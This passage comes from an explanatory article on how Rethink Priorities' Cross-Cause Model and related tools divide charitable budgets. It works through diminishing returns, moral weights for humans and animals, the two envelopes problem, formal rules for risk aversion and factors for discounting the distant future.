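When η differs between options, the size of the budget can change which option gets more money. Suppose the next dollar is worth 10 ÷ x in one option and 1 ÷ x^0.2 in another, where x is the amount already spent on that option in millions of dollars. With $1 million spent on each, the next dollar is worth ten times as much in the first option. The first option gets 93% of a $10 million budget but only 24% of a $100 million budget, because its returns fall much faster.

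The tool also leaves out other funders, treats each cause area as a single option to fund, and assumes that success in one area is independent of success in another. Rethink Priorities warns that this last assumption is likely to be wrong if someone uses the tool to compare charities within one cause area.

### When to concentrate and when to spread

A donor who only wants the highest expected value should put everything in one option if an extra dollar there would still do the most good after the whole gift. This is usually true for small donors, since $1,000 barely changes a fund's marginal returns. It can also be true for a very large donor if one option's returns start far enough above the others'. Rethink Priorities found that the Portfolio Builder usually gave most or all of the budget to existential risk when it maximised expected value. In one example, this held even with optimistic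 settings for the other two areas and pessimistic settings for existential-risk projects' chances of succeeding and of backfiring, because the payoff from success was so large.

The scores in the published run of the Cross-Cause Model are even further apart. Rethink Priorities reports about 10³¹ for Sentinel Bio under that worldview and 20,024 for GiveWell's fund. If each $2 million cut Sentinel Bio's score by 10%, Sentinel Bio would need to receive about $1.2 billion before its score fell to that of GiveWell's fund. On an isoelastic curve with an η of 0.375, all the money in the world would not be enough. Diminishing returns therefore spread money between options with similar scores, such as biosecurity and nuclear policy, but do little to spread it across gaps of this size. A mixture of health and catastrophe funds has to come from something else, such as disagreement between worldviews.

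Splitting a budget does more good than giving it all to the best option when the budget is large enough that, past some point, more money for that option would do less good than money for the next best. *Concave and convex altruism* describes the simplest case, in which two causes have identical, steadily falling returns and giving each half the money does the most good.

Donors who are cautious about risk have another reason to spread their money. If two independent projects each have a 50% chance of achieving nothing, a donor who funds only one has a 50% chance of wasting the whole gift. Funding both cuts that chance to 25%. Rethink Priorities reports that adding a little of this kind of caution in the Portfolio Builder example moved the entire budget out of existential risk and divided it between health and animals.

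The Cross-Cause Fund used the split for $200 million to divide the roughly $700,000 that Webster reported, which is less than one of the model's steps. Rethink Priorities treats each gift as part of the combined giving of a "megadonor", which is large enough to exhaust the best opportunities. That makes sense if the rest of the money arrives, or if other donors' gifts are already reducing the funds' returns along the same curves. Otherwise, the split is too even. In the example with funds A and B, dividing the first $700,000 in the proportions that suit $20 million would achieve 8.6 units per dollar, while giving it all to A would achieve 10.

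### How much a guessed curve matters

Changing fund A's curve, and leaving everything else alone, has these effects on the $20 million budget:

| Change to fund A | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $14 million |
| Starts at 12 instead of 10 | $6 million | $14 million |
| Starts at 20 instead of 10 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Multiplier of 0.5 instead of 0.7 | $4 million | $16 million |
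| Multiplier of 0.8 instead of 0.7 | $8 million | $12 million |
| Multiplier of 0.9 instead of 0.7 | $12 million | $8 million |

Raising the multiplier to 0.9 moves more money than doubling A's opening value does. Yet researchers usually have better evidence for the opening value, because evaluators study what charities have achieved but rarely what they would achieve with five times the money. Duffy's 70% cut to The Humane League's record was a rough guess about one point on such a curve.

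Misjudging a fund's curve can do less harm than the change in the allocation suggests. A funder who thought A's multiplier was 0.9 when it was 0.7 would give A twice the right amount but lose only about a tenth of the achievable value. The loss is small because A and B are of similar quality. It could be much larger if the error sent money to a fund that had run out of useful projects.

### More money than a fund can use

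The Cross-Cause Fund faces that danger. Rethink Priorities says that the recommended sum for some funds could be several times their current budget, which is more than they could spend within a few months. Past grants are a poor guide to how well a fund would use that much money, because they only show what it did with the amounts it had. A fund that has never spent more than $10 million in a year might need new staff, and new organisations to fund, before it could spend $40 million well.

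Rethink Priorities tries to pay out within eight weeks when a fund has good opportunities ready, and otherwise holds some money back until it sees which opportunities appear. Waiting helps because the amount a fund can use depends on how long it has. A fund may be able to use $40 million over three years but not in one, and a returns curve with no stated time period doesn't show that difference.

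Rethink Priorities thinks global health funds can absorb more money than animal welfare funds can and remain highly cost-effective. It gives this as one reason why animal welfare doesn't receive the whole budget.

### Other funders

A fund's position on its curve depends on how much all donors give, and one donor's gift can change what others do. If another funder was about to pay for a project, a new gift to that project frees that funder's money for something else. People in effective altruism call this "funging". A gift can instead draw new funders into a field.

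If a gift displaces a share d of its own value, then:

good done per dollar = (1 − d) × value in the chosen fund + d × value where the displaced money goes

Suppose a donor gives to fund A, which achieves 10 units per dollar. If 60% of the gift displaces money that others would have given, and that money goes instead to work worth 4 units per dollar, the gift achieves 6.4 units per dollar. Fund B, at 8 units per dollar, would have been the better choice if nobody else was likely to support it.

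The Cross-Cause Model leaves these reactions out because hardly anyone has data on what funders would otherwise have done. Rethink Priorities chose funds that are in touch with other funders in their fields. This should reduce the problem, but Rethink Priorities can't predict how funders outside those circles will react. It expects less displacement in small fields, where few others are likely to step in. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022) instead treats the effective-giving community as a single agent. A gift then adds to a common budget, and its value is whatever the last dollar of that budget achieves. This assumption is reasonable for funders who share values and information, but much less so for a government or a foundation with other aims.

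Donors can also use the Portfolio Builder to work out an ideal division for the whole community, compare it with the community's actual spending, and give where the shortfall is largest, as Rethink Priorities suggests. However, *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that a lack of funding is only weak evidence of high value when other funders are well informed and have similar values, since they may have considered and rejected the opportunity. A gap is more promising if the donor knows why others haven't filled it. For example, someone who gives hens real moral weight can expect to find good projects that funders who care only about people have ignored.

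### Less success or more harm

The Cross-Cause Model's returns curves, like its AI multipliers, don't show differences in risk. Suppose a fund's first $2 million has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 8. A later $2 million has an expected value of 4. The chance of success may have fallen to 40%, with no risk of harm, or it may have fallen only to 60%, with a new 20% chance of doing 10 units of harm. The model would multiply the fund's score by 0.5 in both cases.

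Rethink Priorities acknowledges this limitation, which matters most where grantees affect each other, as when several groups lobby the same government on AI. One clumsy campaign can damage the prospects of all the others. The same is true of corporate campaigns for animals when those campaigns depend on public sympathy. Extra money makes this damage more likely if it funds less careful groups. A multiplier that cannot fall below zero can end a fund's share of the budget, but it cannot represent a grant that undoes the good of earlier ones.

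## Comparing different kinds of benefit

The equal-margins rule requires a single scale, but the eight funds' results come in different units. A moral weight converts each kind of benefit into a common unit. In the current version of its model, Rethink Priorities gives a weight of 1 to a year lived with disability (YLD), meaning one full year of health that a living person loses to illness or injury. The weights for the other benefits depend on the worldview. Webster described the common unit as a year of human life instead. Within a single worldview, either unit works, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the ranking of the funds.

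### Health and income

GiveWell (2025) publishes its weights for human benefits and their history. GiveWell's unit is the value of doubling one very poor person's consumption for a year.

| Benefit | Weight |
|---|---|
| Double one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Avert one YLD | 2.3 |
| Avert a lifetime of disability from clubfoot | 30 |
| Avert the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Avert the death of a five-year-old | 134 |
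| Avert the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
| Avert the death of someone over 80 | 12 |

GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* very roughly estimates that $10,000 could double the consumption of about 15 people for a year if given as cash, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Under GiveWell's weights, these results are worth 15, 240 and about 254 units, if the two children are between one and four years old. A slightly higher weight for disability would put clubfoot ahead of malaria. Cash would rank first only for a donor who valued extra income about 17 times as highly as GiveWell does.

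These weights come from asking three groups of people. Until 2019 GiveWell relied on its own staff, who valued a child's life at 48 units and an adult's at 85. It then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports 1,820 respondents. Compared with the staff, the respondents put a higher value on preventing deaths relative to raising incomes, and they valued young children above adults. GiveWell raised both figures to 100. In 2020 it surveyed about 70 of its largest donors on how they valued deaths at different ages, and used their answers to adjust the 100 up or down by age. To get the figure for a YLD, it divided the value of averting a death at each age from ten upwards by the remaining life expectancy at that age, and averaged the results.

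Many of the people surveyed refused to trade lives against cash. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes a 2025 repeat of the work, in which roughly a quarter of respondents said they would not choose cash over saving one more child, however many people received it. The team had added techniques to bring hypothetical answers closer to real choices, but the answers were no more consistent than in 2019. Refusing the trade at any number implies an infinite weight on a life, which would make an ordinary average infinite too. A modeller who wants a finite weight therefore has to exclude these respondents, cap their answers or use the median. GiveWell calls its own approach unsatisfactory and describes it as a collection of "ad hoc projects and practical adjustments".

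Other funders nevertheless trade health against income at similar rates. Coefficient Giving values a healthy year at about 2.9 income doublings. Rethink Priorities published example weights with its March 2026 data of 0.8 for a year lived with disability and 0.3 for an income doubling, a ratio of 2.7. GiveWell's ratio is 2.3.

They differ more over age. A model that counts remaining life-years, as the Cross-Cause Model does, gives more credit for saving a one-year-old than a five-year-old. GiveWell gives slightly less credit for a one-year-old than for a five-year-old, and 37% less for a newborn. A programme that mainly prevents deaths in the first weeks of life therefore scores higher under the Cross-Cause Model than under GiveWell's approach, even if both use the same evidence.

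Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposes measuring income and health by their effects on how people rate their own lives. The unit is the wellbeing-adjusted life-year, or WELLBY, usually defined as a one-point gain on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction for one year. In 2023, GiveWell used this approach to assess StrongMinds, a psychotherapy charity, and still found it less cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities. GiveWell accepts that measuring everything in WELLBYs could produce different moral weights.

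### Whether an animal counts, and how much

Animals can't answer surveys, so their weights have to come from indirect evidence. Rethink Priorities now uses two numbers for each kind of animal under each worldview. The first is the probability that the animal has moral status, meaning that its welfare matters at all. An animal that feels nothing would probably lack it. The second is the conditional weight, which is how much a year of the animal's suffering counts relative to a human YLD if the animal has moral status.

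Multiplying the two gives an expected weight. A species with a 50% chance of counting fully has an expected weight of 0.5, and so does a species that certainly counts half as much as a human. As with the AI multipliers, the equal averages hide a difference in risk. Suppose a campaign averts 1,000 years of suffering. For the species that certainly counts half, it achieves the equivalent of 500 human years. For the other species it achieves either 1,000 or nothing. A cautious donor who would swap that gamble for a certain 300 should score the second campaign at 300, well below the first. (How a worldview makes this kind of adjustment is a matter for its risk profile.)

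If chickens feel nothing, every campaign for them fails, so spreading money over many campaigns doesn't reduce this risk. A malaria programme, by contrast, can fail in one country and still work in another. A single combined weight doesn't show this difference, so Rethink Priorities keeps the numbers separate.

The probability that an animal is sentient is a guess. Rethink Priorities thinks there is no good argument for putting it below 30% for adult pigs, chickens, carp or salmon, or below 1% for the invertebrates it studied.

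### The Moral Weight Project

Between May 2021 and October 2022, Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project estimated how intense experiences can be in 11 farmed species relative to humans. It assumed hedonism, the view that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Given both assumptions, the comparison depends on each species' welfare range, the distance between the best and worst states that one of its members can be in at a given moment.

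Intensity of feeling can't be measured directly, so the researchers started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping an animal learn or choose between options. From these theories they listed more than 100 traits that might go with more intense feelings, and searched the scientific literature for each trait in each species. One is reversal learning, the ability to stop a behaviour that used to bring a reward and switch to another. The researchers then used several models to convert the results into welfare ranges in different ways, and combined the models with a Monte Carlo simulation. They also adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do, and multiplied by the probability of sentience.

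The results below are fractions of the human range.

| Species | Median | Range from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The ranges are so wide that the medians can mislead, because expected value depends on the mean. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a technical document from the project, gives a variant of these estimates in which the median for shrimp is 0.029 and the mean is 0.19. By these figures, using the median in an expected-value calculation would undervalue shrimp more than sixfold. The published figures already include the probability of sentience, so treating 0.332 as the weight for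 chickens conditional on sentience, then multiplying it by that probability, would count the doubt about sentience twice.

A range of 0.332 compares the intensity of a chicken's experience with a person's at a given moment. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person, because a person lives much longer. Valuing a reform also requires further assumptions. In one example from Rethink Priorities, chickens have 10% of the human range, a caged hen is on average halfway from neutral to the worst life she could have, and a cage-free hen is a quarter of the way. If pleasure and pain are equally strong in both species, the reform averts 0.025 DALYs per hen each year. If a chicken's worst pain were nine times as intense as her greatest pleasure, with the same total range, the figure would rise to 0.045.

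Rethink Priorities calls its estimates placeholders and accepts several criticisms of them. The team scored traits as present or absent, although many come in degrees. Bees came out above salmon, which the researchers find implausible but left unchanged because they knew of no non-arbitrary way to correct it. According to Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table*, studies rarely show that an animal lacks a trait. Critics infer that the estimates are probably too high, and the team calls this a good objection, though it treated missing data as a reason to lower an animal's score. *Weighing Animal Worth* says that people who choose this research already care about animals, and predicts that a group not selected in this way would reach much less animal-friendly results.

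Rethink Priorities says that someone who rejects hedonism can still use the numbers, because pleasure and pain also matter a good deal on most other theories. It thinks rejecting hedonism might justify cutting the animals' figures by about two-thirds, but not by much more. Someone who rejects unitarianism, and thinks a human's pain matters more than an equal pain in a hen, could discount the animals' figures by any amount.

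### Neuron counts

A simpler method weights each animal in proportion to its number of neurons. Brian Tomasik's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* gives arguments for and against this. A larger brain performs more of whatever computations matter morally. But an animal also acts as a single unit, however many cells contribute to each decision, and we may care about that unit as well as its parts.

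Rethink Priorities doubts that neuron counts should be the only measure. In the technical document's variant, including them as one model among several lowers the median for chickens only from 0.332 to 0.327. A model that differs sharply from the rest has little effect on a median when there are several others, so the combined figure isn't useful to someone who trusts only neuron counts.

Grilo suggests a formula that covers both positions. It divides the animal's number of neurons by a human's and raises the result to a power. He reports that a power of 0.188 fits fairly well with the welfare ranges in a later book by Bob Fischer. The table applies the formula to chickens, which have about 220 million neurons compared with a human's 86 billion, and to shrimp, which Grilo says have one neuron for every million in a human.

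| Power | Chicken | Shrimp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all count equally) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.188 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 1 (proportional to neurons) | 0.003 | 0.000001 |

No experiment has settled which power is right. The choice changes the weight given to a chicken by a factor of about 130 between the second row and the last, and the weight given to a shrimp by a factor of about 70,000.

### From hens to human years

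With weights in place, a donor can compare a hen campaign with a health programme:

human-equivalent years per dollar = animals per dollar × years each × share of suffering averted × probability of moral status × conditional weight

Suppose each dollar spent on a campaign reaches 10 hens, close to the estimate for cage-free work, and averts a fifth of a year's suffering per hen over one year. With a probability of 0.5 and a conditional weight of 0.1, the result is 10 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.1 human-equivalent years per dollar. That is ten times the 0.01 years per dollar achieved by a health programme that buys a healthy year for $100, the most that Coefficient Giving would now pay.

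The two are equal at a conditional weight of 0.01. A donor should prefer the hens if he or she thinks chickens have an even chance of mattering and, if chickens do matter, would count a hen's year of suffering as more than a hundredth of a person's. If the campaign reached only 5.2 hens per dollar, the low end of the earlier recalculations, the break-even weight would rise to 0.019.

The next table shows the same campaign under different views of chickens. The combined weight is the probability multiplied by the conditional weight.

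| View of chickens | Combined weight | Human-equivalent years per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Weight Project, median | 0.332 | 0.66 |
| The same, cut by two-thirds | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| The example above | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Proportional to neurons, moral status certain | 0.0026 | 0.005 |
| Moral Weight Project, 5th percentile | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The health programme's 0.01 falls between the third and fourth rows, so the Moral Weight Project's own range includes values at which the health programme comes out ahead. Varying hens per dollar across plausible estimates changes the result by a factor of about two, while varying the weights across the disputed range changes it by a factor of more than a hundred.

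### The two envelopes problem

A donor who can't choose between these weights may want to average them. The average, however, depends on which species serves as the unit.

Suppose the donor thinks a chicken's year is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 0.0001 of a human's. Measured in human years, a chicken's year is worth about 0.05 on average, and the hen campaign does ten times as much good per dollar as the health programme, as before. Measured in chicken-years, a human year is worth either 10 or 10,000, which averages 5,005. The health programme's 0.01 human years per dollar are then worth about 50 chicken-years, compared with the 2 averted by the hen campaign. The health programme now does 25 times as much good per dollar, even though the donor's beliefs haven't changed.

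The two envelopes problem is named after a puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. Someone holding one envelope reasons that the other is equally likely to contain half as much or twice as much, which averages 1.25 times as much, so it always seems better to switch. In the moral version, the choice of unit affects which theory gets more influence. If a human year has a fixed value, more is at stake when chickens matter a lot, but if a chicken year has a fixed value, more is at stake when humans matter enormously.

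Holden Karnofsky raised the problem for funders in 2018. He found the human unit more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing it. The problem is one form of Coefficient Giving's worry that its worldviews may have no shared scale.

*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* defends the Moral Weight Project's use of the human unit. People know from experience how bad their own pain is, and learning that chickens suffer intensely would not change how much a migraine hurts. The uncertainty is about what the chicken feels, so the human value should stay fixed while the chicken's varies. On this account, the donor's doubt is factual, like doubt about how many dollars an unfamiliar currency is worth.

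Michael St. Jules reaches a similar conclusion in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, and adds that a chicken cannot serve as the unit if it might have no moral weight, because the value of a human would then be infinite or undefined. But he finds the same problem within human ethics, because people can be unsure whether a pain matters more than a frustrated wish. He would run a separate calculation with each as the unit, then settle the differences with a method that needs no common scale.

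Tomasik agrees that averaging works when the doubt is about facts, but says it fails when the doubt is about values. Multiplying all the scores a moral theory gives to actions by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks them, but it makes the theory dominate any average. He would instead divide the money as if supporters of each theory were bargaining as factions in a parliament.

Which answer applies depends on why someone takes neuron counts seriously. Someone who thinks fewer neurons probably produce fainter pain is uncertain about a fact, and can average in human units. But the view that the same pain matters less in a smaller brain is a value judgement, and the argument for fixing the human value doesn't apply to it. Many people probably hold both views to some degree.

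A commenter on the Moral Weight Project's defence objected to the human unit with a story about two astronauts, a human and an alien, who can save only one of their two companions, also a human and an alien. Suppose that value depends on the number of neurons. The human gives the alien a 50% chance of having as many neurons as a human, a 25% chance of having a tenth as many and a 25% chance of having ten times as many. The average is about three times the human number, so the human should save the alien. The alien reasons the same way and tries to save the human. The commenter thought that two people in matching positions could not both be right to prefer the other's species. The reply was that their positions don't match, since each knows only its own experience. This is fair if introspection reveals how intense an experience is on some absolute scale, but nobody in the exchange showed that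 it does.

The Cross-Cause Model gives a human YLD a weight of 1 in every worldview, so any method that averages scores across worldviews adopts the human unit. Methods that allocate a separate share of the budget according to each worldview never have to compare the scores. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* uses the problem to criticise some common arguments for funding animal work. It says that the problem does not defeat the case for animals by itself, and recommends working out the results under each credible theory separately.

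### The gap in the quiz

The Donor Compass quiz launched with four ready-made answers about how much animals matter. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' launch announcement, Grilo pointed out a large gap between the lowest two. "Only humans matter" gives animals a weight of zero. The next answer, that animals matter much less than humans, gives a shrimp 0.1% of a human's weight after allowing for the chance that shrimp feel nothing. A weight proportional to the number of neurons would be a thousand times smaller. Grilo said that he, Laing and the philosopher William MacAskill held views inside the gap.

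The gap can change an allocation. Suppose a project averts 1,000 years of shrimp suffering per dollar. If a shrimp counts for 0.1% as much as a human, that is worth one human year, a hundred times as much as the health programme above. If it counts for one millionth as much, the project is worth a tenth as much as the programme. A user who believes the lower figure has to pick an answer that either greatly overstates the value of shrimp or sets it at zero.

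Grilo proposed adding an answer based on neuron counts and, if the quiz could have only four answers, merging the middle two. Davis agreed that more low weights could be valuable. He said the team had simplified the quiz after feedback from early testers and might reconsider, and that people with detailed opinions about animals should enter their own numbers in the advanced mode. Grilo replied that the preset answers should still cover the range of reasonable disagreement. Grilo's argument is stronger, because the people most likely to rely on a preset are those who won't open the advanced mode.

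Grilo also suggested letting users spread their credence over several answers. Laing preferred the existing questions because most people can understand them. Rethink Priorities' current methodology separates moral status from conditional weight, but it doesn't list the quiz's presets or mention a new preset between zero and 0.1%. The Cross-Cause Fund doesn't depend on the quiz, since its split at launch was based on 14 worldviews with a wide range of animal weights.

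## Setting attitudes to risk and to the distant future

Moral weights put every fund's results into one unit, but each fund still has a range of possible results. To rank the funds under a given worldview, the model reduces each range to one score. The score depends on the worldview's risk profile, which sets how much unlikely results count, and on factors that set how much results count in each future period. Rethink Priorities' analysis suggests that attitudes to risk and to the unknowable future, along with views about animals, matter at least as much to an allocation as cost-effectiveness does.

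### Scoring a gamble

Suppose one grant has a 1% chance of producing 10,000 units of good and otherwise produces nothing. Another grant of the same size produces 50 units for certain. The usual way to compare them is by expected value, which in symbols is:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Multiplying each possible result v by its probability p and adding the products gives the gamble a score of 100 and the certain grant a score of 50. A risk-neutral donor therefore funds the gamble, despite its 99% chance of failure.

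Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, sets out an alternative called risk-weighted expected utility. It lists the results from worst to best, starts with the worst, and adds each improvement on it:

score = v₁ + r(P₂) × (v₂ − v₁) + r(P₃) × (v₃ − v₂) + …

P₂ is the probability of getting v₂ or better, P₃ the probability of getting v₃ or better, and so on. The function r expresses the donor's attitude to risk. If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the score equals the expected value. If r squares them, improvements that come only with good luck count for less. Buchak's example is a trip to the beach worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The expected value is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. With squared probabilities, the score is 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

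Squaring turns the 1% chance in the grant example into 0.01%, so the gamble scores 1 against the certain grant's 50. A much milder function would also change the choice. Raising the probability to the power of 1.15, instead of 2, lowers the gamble's score to about 50.

Economists traditionally explain caution by noting that a person's second million dollars buys less happiness than the first, so a safe million can be better than an even chance of two. This explanation doesn't apply easily to charity, because the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. Under Buchak's rule, a donor can value every life equally and still be cautious. She argues that rationality doesn't require any particular r.

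A simpler method is to discount extreme results directly. The gamble's 10,000 units fall in the top 1% of its results, so if a donor counts everything above the 97.5th percentile at half its value, the gamble scores 50, the same as the certain grant. If the donor counts those results at a quarter of their value, the gamble scores 25, less than the certain grant.

### The Cross-Cause Model's discount on extreme results

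The Cross-Cause Model has a steeper discount of this kind. Rethink Priorities describes it in the guide to its launch data as the "upside skeptical" profile. Results up to the 97.5th percentile count in full. Above that, the weight falls with the percentile p:

weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

The weight is 1% at the 99th percentile and zero from the 99.9th upward. The model then divides by the average weight, so a grant with a guaranteed result keeps its full score. The gamble now scores about 0.3, while the guaranteed grant still scores 50.

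Rethink Priorities has published how changing only the attitude to risk affects five funds. It kept the human-only, far-future worldview from its earlier run.

| Fund | Neutral about risk | Upside sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell's fund | 20,024 | 19,796 |
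| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The health funds' scores barely change, because their best results are not far above their typical ones. The catastrophe funds' scores go from hugely positive to hugely negative, because the profile discounts extreme benefits but leaves extreme harms at full weight. This moves a $10 million budget from Sentinel Bio to GiveWell's fund. Suppose the gamble also had a 0.5% chance of doing 10,000 units of harm. Its expected value would be 50, but its upside-sceptical score would be about −51. Small chances of vast harm, unlike small chances of vast benefit, can therefore still decide the allocation. In a comment under Rethink Priorities' launch announcement, Michael St. Jules mentioned a version that discounts extremes in both directions.

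The launch version had eight risk profiles. One multiplied every harm by five. Several used weighted linear utility, a rule from Bottomley and Williamson (2023) that gives less weight to larger benefits and up to double weight to harms. The most cautious profile combined the discount on extreme benefits with extra weight on harms.

In the current version, Rethink Priorities gives each worldview a "skeptical profile" as well as a risk profile. The skeptical profile represents distrust of the simulations' most extreme results, and the risk profile represents caution about gambles even when the odds are accurate. A donor can have either attitude without the other. For example, someone who worries about the optimizer's curse may distrust a very high estimate but still be happy to take long shots when the odds are accurate.

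Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the 97.5% threshold is a judgement call and that another threshold would have given different results. In the example, moving it to the 99.5th percentile would let half of the gamble's 1% chance count in full. The gamble would then score 75 if the rest counted at half, or 62.5 if it counted at a quarter, and would win either way. The model's own curve is also very sensitive near the threshold. Raising the gamble's chance of success from 1% to 3% would triple its expected value but lift its upside-sceptical score from 0.3 to 84.

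Another choice is whether to apply the discount to single grants or to a whole fund. A fund that makes 100 independent grants like the gamble will probably have at least one success, so applying the discount to the fund's total gives a score of about 93 per grant, compared with 0.3 for a grant scored alone. Pooling helps much less when all the grants depend on one uncertain fact, such as whether chickens feel anything or whether humanity has a vast future.

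### Three kinds of risk aversion

Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which introduces a 2023 series of reports, distinguishes three things a cautious donor may want to avoid: the worst states of the world, making no difference or doing harm, and acting on unknown probabilities. Trying to avoid one of these can favour a grant that trying to avoid another would count against.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that shrimp can suffer, and that if they can, the world contains 1,000 units of shrimp suffering. One grant would remove 100 of those units. Another would do 10 units of good for people whether or not shrimp can suffer. Both grants have an expected value of 10. The table shows the results of applying Buchak's rule, with squared probabilities, first to the state of the world after the grant and then to the difference the grant makes.

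| Grant | World if shrimp suffer | World if they don't | Score for the world | Score for the difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For shrimp | −900 | 0 | −171 | 1 |
| For people | −990 | +10 | −180 | 10 |

A donor who most wants to avoid a terrible world funds the shrimp grant, because it helps in the worst case, while one who most wants to avoid wasting money funds the grant for people. *Causes and uncertainty* similarly reports that aversion to the worst outcomes favours helping insects and shrimp in general, while the other two kinds of aversion favour helping animals that are more certain to be sentient.

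Aversion to unknown probabilities, usually called ambiguity aversion, needs a different formula. Suppose nobody knows the gamble's chance of success, but it could reasonably be anything from 0.1% to 1.9%. Its expected value could then be anything from 10 to 190. A rule that Buchak describes, α-maximin, mixes the two ends of the range:

score = α × lowest expected value + (1 − α) × highest expected value

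The gamble scores 100 when α is 0.5, ties with the certain 50 when α is about 0.78, and scores 10 for a donor who considers only the lowest figure. Buchak concludes that ambiguity aversion, like caution about risk, can be a good reason to divide money among several charities.

Caring about the difference one makes oneself is the hardest of these attitudes to defend on impartial grounds. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the world is worth 10 (heads) or 0 (tails). A grant would lower the value by 9 if the coin lands heads and raise it by 11 if it lands tails. The grant would therefore replace an even chance of 0 or 10 with an even chance of 1 or 11, which is plainly better. But a donor who looks at the difference made, and squares the probability of the better result, values the grant at −9 + 0.25 × 20, or −4, and turns it down. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that Greaves and colleagues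 (2022) have argued against this attitude, but thinks it is common and that theorists have neglected it.

People also confuse the different attitudes to risk. In the comments on the launch announcement, Grilo argued that cage-free campaigns do badly under aversion to the worst outcomes, because their effects on soil animals might be very harmful. In his model, the world's welfare was fixed without the campaign and could end up higher or lower with it. St. Jules replied that the world's welfare is uncertain without the campaign too, and that swapping the two options in the model reverses its conclusion. Grilo agreed that neither version was right, but still thought the campaigns did badly under the other two kinds of aversion.

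### What the 2023 research found

*How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy's report in Rethink Priorities' 2023 series, applied several formal rules to projects in three cause areas. Without risk aversion, it estimated that $1,000 averts 19 DALYs through the Against Malaria Foundation and 38 through stunning shrimp before slaughter. It estimated that a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp ponds would avert about 1,500 for the same amount, though Duffy had no evidence of what it would cost or whether it would work.

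Duffy described a donor's caution by asking how likely a gamble to save 1,000 people must be to succeed before the donor prefers it to saving 10 people for certain. A risk-neutral donor would require 1%. A donor who cares about making a difference and requires 3% would not fund any of the existential-risk projects in the report. Requiring 3% is fairly mild caution, equivalent in Buchak's formula to raising the probability to a power of about 1.3, which would give the gamble above a score of 24. For a donor who requires 5%, the ammonia project's lead over malaria nets falls below a factor of ten.

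Risk aversion also changed rankings within global health. A campaign for road safety laws, with a 24% chance of success, had about the same expected value as malaria nets. Low to moderate aversion to making no difference cut the campaign's value relative to nets by at least half.

Aversion to the worst outcomes had a very different effect on existential-risk work. Assuming their effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years, existential-risk projects were 5 to 100 times as cost-effective as the next best option, both under expected value and under Buchak's rule with no ambiguity aversion. Assuming only 100 to 1,000 years, they were about as cost-effective as cage-free campaigns. Another report in the series counted only the next few generations and found existential-risk work competitive with animal work and probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health.

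Cage-free campaigns were the most robust option. They averted more than ten times as much suffering per dollar as malaria nets under almost every rule and level of caution, and scored negative only at the highest level of caution under weighted linear utility. But this result depends on Rethink Priorities' own welfare ranges, which average 0.29 for hens, assuming they are sentient. Duffy also considered ranges between 0.01 and 0.04, and thought the campaigns would probably still be ahead, though by less than a factor of ten. A weight proportional to neuron count would be lower still, at about 0.003. The report also left out indirect effects and diminishing returns, so its result applies only to small gifts to campaigns that mainly affect hens.

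### Effects that fade and effects nobody can judge

The launch version of the Cross-Cause Model gave each worldview one factor for each of six periods. For one kind of benefit:

score = moral weight × sum over the periods of (value in the period × factor for the period)

Rethink Priorities' published example uses factors of 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. They reduce the GiveWell fund's 13,006 life-years by less than 1%, because most of that benefit falls in the first period. For the existential-risk funds, the last factor reduces about 10³² life-years to 10³¹. It would have to be about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ to bring the result down to the GiveWell fund's total score of 20,024. Nobody's views about the future are precise enough to choose between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻³⁰. In practice, under a risk-neutral worldview, the last period determines the result unless its factor is set to zero.

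A single factor for every year after 500 also hides large differences between those years. Suppose a grant's effect has a 0.1% chance of disappearing each year. It then has a 61% chance of surviving for 500 years, but only about a 0.005% chance of surviving for 10,000. If the future lasts a billion years and every year has equal value, the right factor for the last period is about 0.0000006, far below the 0.1 in the example.

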